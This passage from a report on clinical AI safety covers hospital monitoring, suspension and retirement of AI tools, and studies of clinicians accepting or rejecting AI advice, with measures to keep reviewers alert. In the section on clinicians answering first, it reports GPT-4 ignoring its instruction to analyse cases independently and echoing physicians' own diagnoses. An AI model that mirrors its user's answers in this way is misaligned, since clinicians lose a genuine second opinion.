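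The registry measures, among other things, how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report, according to Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry*. Agreement is easy to measure because the report already exists, but it can overstate the tool's accuracy when radiologists miss the same findings. Suppose radiologists confirm all 450 bleeds that the CT tool flags and find only half of the 50 it misses. The reports then contain 475 bleeds, and the tool appears to have a sensitivity of 95% instead of 90%. If radiologists stopped checking unflagged scans, its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The registry can show whether a department differs from others, but the department needs its own audit to find out whether its radiologists are catching the tool's misses.

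### When the software changes

In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise some future updates in advance. Congress created this option, the predetermined change control plan, in December 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Some plans may allow the software to adapt to a particular hospital, so two hospitals could have different versions of one product.

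Patients get improvements sooner this way, but staff may find that what they know about the tool is out of date. Suppose an authorised update to the CT tool raises its sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers its specificity from 92% to 90%:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a year | 1,210 | 1,425 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 37% | 33% |
| Missed bleeds a year | 50 | 25 |
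| Unflagged scans for each missed bleed | 176 | 343 |

The alert rate rises from 12% to 14%, which could set off an alarm on the control chart. The old accuracy limits are also wrong, because the hospital now expects about two missed bleeds a month. If sensitivity later fell back to 90%, missed bleeds would double to four a month, well below the eight that would trigger an investigation.

Before a new version goes live, the safety lead needs the date of the update, the version number and the expected performance. They should start new charts from the day of the update. The hospital can also ask to run the new version silently for a few weeks first. This preparation will matter more if the FDA goes ahead with its idea of accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring.

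### Suspension and retirement

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The nurses noticed the change, as a control chart is meant to do, and the hospital had someone to listen to them and a way to turn the alerts off. Wong and colleagues concluded in 2021 that hospitals using AI in clinical care have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. In Europe, Article 26 of the AI Act will make suspension a legal duty in some circumstances.

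It is easier to make such decisions if the hospital has agreed on the rules beforehand. For the CT tool, they might look like this:

| What happens | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| The status bar turns red | Duty radiologist | Reads all scans in order of clinical urgency, phones imaging IT |
| The alert rate leaves its limits | Imaging IT lead | Checks for a new scanner, protocol or software version the same day |
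| 8 missed bleeds in a month | Safety lead | Reviews the missed scans and audits a sample of unflagged ones |
| 11 missed bleeds in a month | Clinical lead | Suspends the tool and informs the manufacturer |
| The audit finds that the problem is fixed | AI committee | Runs the tool silently, then decides whether to restart it |

Hospitals seem to find it harder to retire software than to suspend it. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version of its sepsis model in real time. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the replacement came out. To switch, a hospital has to train the new version on local records and choose a new threshold. A hospital that had tested the old version on its own patients would at least know how well it worked for them when deciding whether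 to delay the switch.

### How many hospitals test their AI

Chang and colleagues' survey has the most recent national figures on local testing. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI through their record software. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% monitored or evaluated models after putting them into use. Very few said they did none of this. Most of the remaining hospitals said they didn't know, including 18% when asked about monitoring.

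Fewer hospitals tested all or most of their models. For accuracy the share rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and for bias from 44% to 57%. It also varied a lot between types of hospital:

| Tested or monitored all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After go-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hospitals (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large hospitals (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
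| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Hospitals in a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Independent hospitals differ from those in a system much more than small hospitals differ from large ones. A small hospital in a large group can probably use the group's data scientists, but an independent one has to find its own or trust the vendor.

These answers come from one person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals didn't respond. The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were, because comparing 50 alerts with patients' charts and running a model silently on 198,494 visits could both count as evaluating a model.

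Hospitals also have more and more to test. By 2025, 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier, and hospitals with any AI used it for about nine purposes on average (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Few can do a six-month silent run for each. One health system plans to give applications from known and trusted vendors a quick review and save the full evaluation for riskier tools (Becker's Hospital Review, *The AI and data rules CIOs won't leave behind in 2026*). Ranking tools by risk makes sense, but a vendor's reputation is a poor guide to risk, because many hospitals would have counted Epic as a trusted vendor in 2018.

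## How often clinicians accept wrong AI advice

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients learns how often the tool is wrong, but not *d*, the share of those errors that its clinicians will correct. Researchers estimate *d* in experiments, mostly by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice and recording their answers. Clinicians gave the right answer in roughly 20% to 60% of the cases where the advice was wrong, depending on the task and their experience. They also rejected a good deal of correct advice. In a 2026 study that reported both problems, rejecting correct advice caused more errors than switching from a right answer to a wrong one.

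### Following the software, and missing what it missed

The FDA distinguishes two forms of automation bias. Following wrong advice is called an error of commission, and missing something because the software gave no prompt is called an error of omission.

In the best-known experiment on errors of commission, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

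| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and still got more than half of these cases wrong.

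The table compares radiologists' scores with right and wrong advice. It has no scores without advice, because every radiologist saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so some of the gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 60% on their own, wrong advice lowered their score by 40 percentage points, rather than the full 60.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the software had marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each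 group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that wrong AI advice doesn't affect experts, especially given the mammography results.

There is less evidence on errors of omission, where clinicians miss what the AI missed, but it is more worrying for a triage tool. In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI had wrongly failed to flag a case. They therefore seem to have missed more cancers at least partly because they searched these images less thoroughly.

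If the same happened with the 50 bleeds a year that the CT tool misses, radiologists would find about 20 of them instead of about 36. The exact numbers would differ in practice, because the study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors. But a manufacturer that lists the standard reading as a safeguard against missed bleeds assumes that the tool doesn't affect how well radiologists read unflagged scans, and this study suggests that it might.

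### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

One likely cause is anchoring, in which people who see a suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust too little. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the supposed AI when it suggested too high a category.

Clinicians also learn to trust a system that is usually right. A radiologist, for example, may come to think of unflagged scans as safe. If software leaves an important finding out of 2% of draft reports, a radiologist who signs 20 drafts a day would get one with an omission only about every two and a half days, and most checks would seem like a waste of time.

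Checking AI output also takes effort, and people defer to it more when it is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Heavy workloads presumably make people defer more, but the main experiments didn't vary the workload, so they can't show by how much.

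Fluent writing makes wrong advice harder to spot, and cited sources can have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians a language-model assistant called CORA that answers dermatology questions and shows passages from guidelines and textbooks. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so cases with convincing citations may also have been harder.

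Sometimes AI makes clinicians more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's. Those who changed a category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI's output had shown them something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

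Clinicians can also be misled by wrong advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels.

### Trained physicians are still vulnerable

An obvious response is to teach clinicians how language models fail. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared first as a preprint and then in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

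Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations without errors and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

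| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the reasoning score gives credit for plausible alternatives, supporting and opposing evidence, and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore choose the wrong diagnosis and still earn points.

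These averages also include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered the reasoning score only in the cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

The physicians in this trial were still susceptible to flawed AI advice after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group, or whether flawed advice was worse than none, because both groups had access to the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with ChatGPT-5.1, used a similar design to test a remedy. The researchers again planted the errors themselves, so the trial can't show whether newer models mislead physicians less often.

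Clinical experience seems to help more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than medical students did. One of the researchers explained that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

### When results contradict the AI

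Physicians might also learn that an AI is wrong from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on this, with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

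The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and didn't work at all in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
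| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Physicians gave the drug to the "highly sensitive" patients more often and believed it worked better in those patients. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability above the midpoint of the scale. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI had a significant effect on how they gave out the drug.

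By following the labels, the physicians lost evidence about whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had few to compare with the treated ones. About 13 of the "less sensitive" patients went untreated, and the average rating of the drug for them was almost exactly right. But the shortage of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, physicians left 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw as many recoveries without the drug as with it, and still thought it was moderately effective.

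No group worked without labels, so the AI may not have caused the belief that a useless drug works. People also make that mistake without AI, especially when most patients recover anyway. The difference between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the AI's influence.

The task was also very artificial. Physicians had no medical history to consult, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the AI had been validated. In practice, doctors are usually right to trust an established classification over their impressions of 60 patients, so performance monitoring is a better way to find out that the classification is wrong.

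### When it is reasonable to defer

A clinician who accepts wrong advice hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. In 219 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78%. A physician who knew this and had no other way to tell who was right should have switched to CORA's answer every time, giving up 48 right answers to gain 171.

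Situations like this are probably becoming more common. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a *Science* paper in which OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, consistently outperformed physicians on a range of difficult tasks, including real emergency department cases.

The term "automation bias" fits better when clinicians ignore evidence that would have exposed the error or, like the readers in the eye-tracking study, miss something they would have found without the AI. It is often impossible to tell whether automation bias caused a single wrong answer, because people and software get some of the same cases wrong independently.

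Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8% of the time if they saw its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they did not.

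So seeing the AI may have accounted for about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Without the hidden condition, readers might have attributed all 55.8 points to automation bias. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which doctors listed a correct diagnosis (among up to three) from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

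### Rejecting correct advice

Ignoring correct AI advice leaves the patient just as badly off as accepting wrong advice, but this under-reliance gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because it rarely looks like an AI safety incident.

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) drew attention to the problem. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases either with the usual resources or with those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

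The trial didn't measure why the AI's advantage disappeared. Some physicians may have ignored good advice, but Sánchez lists other explanations the researchers suggested, including poor prompting, along with physicians sticking to their first diagnosis. A physician who asks GPT-4 a vague question and gets a vague answer has received no correct advice to reject.

Later trials found that AI assistance helped physicians, but physicians with AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions rather than only diagnosing. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians did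 better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but not better than the AI alone. It also cites 2026 systematic reviews in which assisted clinicians outperformed unassisted ones on average on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely and many studies had a substantial risk of bias.

According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, suggests that people and AI together do better than the people alone when the people are better than the model, but worse than the model alone when the model is better. Even in the second case, a physician may do better with the AI than without it.

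According to the same page, people with high expertise are the most reluctant to use algorithmic advice. Experience may therefore protect clinicians against wrong advice partly by making them less willing to take any advice. If so, a hospital that assigns its most senior radiologists to check a very accurate tool would catch more of the tool's errors but also reject more of its correct findings.

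Clinicians can also accept only part of a suggestion. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose six complicated sepsis cases in which their AI tended to do worse than doctors. They asked 228 critical care physicians to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, and a panel of five experts rated every option. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have produced one of the best choices only 31.8% of the time.

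Many physicians moved to a treatment one step away from the AI's recommendation, such as accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs. They did this more selectively when the advice was poor, and these adjusted plans were much more often optimal than plans further away. Unaided physicians chose a best option 47.1% of the time, but the difference from 56.3% wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that weak advice improves decisions. It does show that physicians can do far better than the advice they receive, and that a log recording only "accepted" or "rejected" wouldn't capture how they do it.

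### One study in the formula

Chanda and colleagues' counts make it possible to calculate both *d* and *w*, the share of correct outputs that reviewers turn into wrong answers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and sources after each one, and could then change their own answer. This produced 736 decisions. CORA was wrong in 92 of them, and the physician's final answer was right in 31 of those. CORA was right in the other 644, and the final answer was wrong in 67. So:

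- *e* = 92 / 736 = 12.5%
- *d* = 31 / 92 = 33.7%
- *w* = 67 / 644 = 10.4%

and the error rate after review is:

**0.125 × 0.663 + 0.875 × 0.104 ≈ 0.174**

Physicians alone were wrong 29.2% of the time, physicians with CORA 17.4%, and CORA alone 12.5%. Physicians were much more accurate with CORA, but their review made its answers worse overall.

The 128 final errors break down as follows:

| What happened | Final errors |
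|---|---|
| The physician was wrong and didn't adopt CORA's right answer | 61 |
| Both were wrong from the start | 44 |
| The physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 17 |
| The physician changed a right answer although CORA agreed with it | 6 |

The physicians made more than three times as many errors by not adopting CORA's correct advice as by giving up a right answer for its wrong one. To do better than CORA alone, they would have had to answer wrongly on fewer than 31 (about 4.8%) of the 644 times CORA was right, while still catching the same 31 errors.

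This doesn't mean that a dermatology clinic should let CORA decide. The researchers used only questions for which the system had found enough evidence, so it probably did better than it would on arbitrary questions. The physicians couldn't examine a patient or consult a textbook. They also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and people may defend an answer they have already given. A radiologist who edits a draft report starts from the AI's version, so *w* might be lower there, and so might *d*.

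### From planted errors to real clinics

Researchers plant errors because waiting for real ones would take too long. The supposed AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial, half of the cases in one group contained errors. Hospitals would be unlikely to keep using a tool that was wrong this often.

The total harm depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 25% of errors. Among 1,000 outputs, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time leaves 225 errors after review (ignoring any that the reviewers introduce), while an AI that is wrong 1% of the time leaves 7.5. Even if reviewers became complacent with the better AI and caught only 10% of its errors, 9 would remain. The fall from 80% to 20% in the mammography experiment is therefore not a forecast for breast screening.

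It is less clear whether *d* itself is higher or lower in practice. Frequent errors could make participants more alert, so the experiments may overestimate how many errors clinicians catch at work. A clinician who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row is probably less alert than one who has just spotted two mistakes. But the experiments could also underestimate *d*, because participants may take less care with fictitious patients, who can't be harmed. Clinicians at work can ask the patient another question, order a test or call a colleague, and they know they may be held responsible for the result.

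Researchers write planted errors to be plausible and important, whereas real errors range from absurd to almost invisible. A hospital's own *d* also depends on the mix of real errors it sees, which changes whenever the model changes.

Experiments are still useful for showing that an effect exists and for comparing groups, such as junior and senior readers, under the same conditions. Measuring *d* during routine care is much harder. If 2% of draft reports contain an important omission, a hospital would need to have about 2,500 drafts checked independently to find 50 omissions. Even then, if radiologists had caught half of them, the estimate of *d* would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

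## Measures meant to keep reviewers alert

Making clinicians more sceptical of AI can lead them to correct more of its errors, but it can also lead them to wrongly change more of its correct outputs. A good measure therefore has to help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and few of the measures researchers have tested clearly do this.

### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation of the software's answer is supposed to help the doctor see when a wrong answer was reached for a bad reason. For medical images, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the answer. If the software diagnoses pneumonia and the map highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis.

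In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published a large test of this idea. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants made diagnoses from written cases of patients with respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. Each clinician was meant to see two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

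| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, but this could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better). Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the loss.

Other studies also found little or no benefit from simple explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. Showing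 them which facts most affected the AI's suggestion influenced them no more than showing the suggestion alone. There was also no relationship between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions, so a hospital can't rely on staff preferences to choose a display.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, presumably because an explanation can also persuade.

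An explanation helps only with the part of the output it covers. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that stages cancers, one explanation format let radiologists verify individual lesions but not how the software derived the stage from them. The format they trusted most gave the deepest explanation and took more mental effort.

Showing where the software found something may be more useful. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists fake AI results for 90 chest X-rays, including four cancers wrongly called "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, 33.0% with it, and 20.7% when it also drew a box around each finding it reported. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on flagged images and left more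 attention for the others. But these rates come from only four X-rays, and the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped.

### Written explanations from a language model

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which a doctor may find easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

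Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but hardly in comparison with the diagnosis alone:

| What radiologists saw | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (top answer) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 30% |

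The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. GPT-4 was right more often when it worked in steps, which probably accounts for some of the benefit. The steps still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for this, but no significant advantage among cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong.

The result for the list of five diagnoses fits poorly with the FDA's 2022 guidance, which favoured lists of options over a single recommendation. The researchers suggest that such a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

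### Displayed confidence

Software can show a confidence level for each answer, so that clinicians look hardest where errors are likely. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence levels.

Suppose software drafts 10,000 radiology reports and leaves an important finding out of 200 of them. It marks 1,000 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 120 of the omissions. Without the marks, radiologists catch half of all omissions, or 100. With the marks, they catch 90% of the omissions in marked drafts, but they check the rest less carefully and catch only 20% of the omissions there, for a total of 124. If the marked drafts contained only 60 of the omissions, radiologists would catch 82, fewer than without the marks. At these rates, the marks help only if the marked drafts contain at least 43% of the omissions.

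Radiologists could also get used to the marks, since 880 of the 1,000 marked drafts have nothing missing. If this lowered their catch rate on marked drafts from 90% to 60%, the total number of incomplete drafts caught would fall from 124 to 88.

There is some evidence that people do relax. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, displaying the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports that nine physicians trusted AI outlines of diseased tissue more when they could see the AI's uncertainty, and reviewed each outline in 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2. They may have been faster because the display directed them to the right places or because they checked less. Counting the errors they caught would distinguish between these explanations.

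### A nudge with a traffic light

The strongest result for a confidence signal comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which physicians with at least 10 hours of training on language models worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to set expectations. The other was a rating of the recommendation at hand, averaged from three language models of different families, with a colour:

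- red if the rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians in which those who saw behavioural cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is a worthwhile gain for a measure that is easy to add to a screen.

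The 7.6-point gain is also an average over cases with sound and flawed advice, and the effect on each matters. If the cues changed nothing in the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores in the flawed cases by about 15 points. If they instead made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered scores there by 3 points, they raised scores in the flawed cases by about 18. Both patterns give the same average, but in a hospital where 5% of recommendations contain an error, the first would raise the average score by 0.8 points and the second would lower it by 1.9.

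The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it is. Other language models can probably spot an error a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's text more easily than one ChatGPT makes, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. All three might then agree with it, and the light would be green. Since the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show how much the light contributed.

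The wording of advice may matter too. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with AI more often when its advice was worded as instructions than when it was worded as neutral information.

### The clinician's own judgement first

One measure meant to prevent anchoring asks clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first.

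The eight were less likely to report a finding that the AI had flagged (65% against 71%). They rarely reconsidered, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. For the findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree most, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering first raised accuracy by 4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 when the AI was right. On these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on 6% of all findings. The differences are small and uncertain, so the threshold is only a rough estimate, but 6% is far below it.

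Studies of human patients don't clearly favour answering first either. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 physicians scored 85% when a customised GPT-4 gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. For finding nodules on chest CT, however, the European guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that several studies found readers were faster but performed slightly worse when they saw the AI's marks from the start.

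Letting people choose when to ask for advice has a similar problem. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a non-medical experiment, people who requested advice were more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong, and overall performance didn't significantly improve.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can anchor on the clinician's diagnoses. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse the case independently, but its suggestions included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it wasn't given them. The AI's second opinion may therefore mostly repeat the physician's. Software could avoid this by sending the model only the case.

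Still, if a hospital records the clinician's first answer as well as the final one, it can see which decisions the AI changed, and an audit can then determine whether those changes were improvements. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit.

### Requiring a reason

A hospital could require clinicians to give a reason whenever they accept or reject the AI's output, in the hope that they will look again before writing one. Jackson and colleagues did not find this requirement among the factors in their 45 studies, so the case for it rests mainly on argument.

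In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed only their confidence mostly explained that they trusted the AI more than themselves. This suggests how requiring reviewers to give a reason could fail, since a field that accepts "agree with AI" wouldn't make anyone look at the image again.

Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists in some sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. For eight healthy patients whom the AI wrongly called abnormal, radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time when the results would stay on file and 80.5% when they wouldn't. Radiologists seem a little less willing to contradict an AI when the file will show the disagreement, even in an experiment without legal consequences.

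A rule that requires reasons only for overrides could increase this reluctance, but it would also take the least staff time. If each reason takes ten seconds to write, giving one for all 10,000 of the CT tool's scans would take 28 hours a year, while giving one only when rejecting the 760 false alerts would take about two.

### Training and inserted test cases

The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still followed flawed advice after 20 hours of training. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies. In the few that examined clinicians' knowledge of AI, knowing more either had no effect on their decisions or made them worse, so there is little reason to expect general lessons about AI to work better. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their own performance with the AI, though such feedback seems a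 more promising kind of training.

Inserted test cases could supply that feedback. The hospital would mix drafts with known errors into the normal queue, tell the radiologist afterwards whether they caught each one, and keep the test drafts out of real patients' records. If a radiologist signs 20 drafts a day, adding one test draft a day would raise the number of drafts with omissions from about two to about seven in five days, and would add 5% to their reading. After 100 test drafts, the hospital could also estimate the share of errors the radiologist catches to within about 10 percentage points, without anyone rechecking thousands of reports.

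The estimate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, so the hospital should plant copies of real errors from past audits. The added errors could also make radiologists distrust the software. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. A test programme should therefore include correct drafts and count how many of them radiologists wrongly change.

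### A second checker

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) simulated a second human check. An AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with the marks visible.

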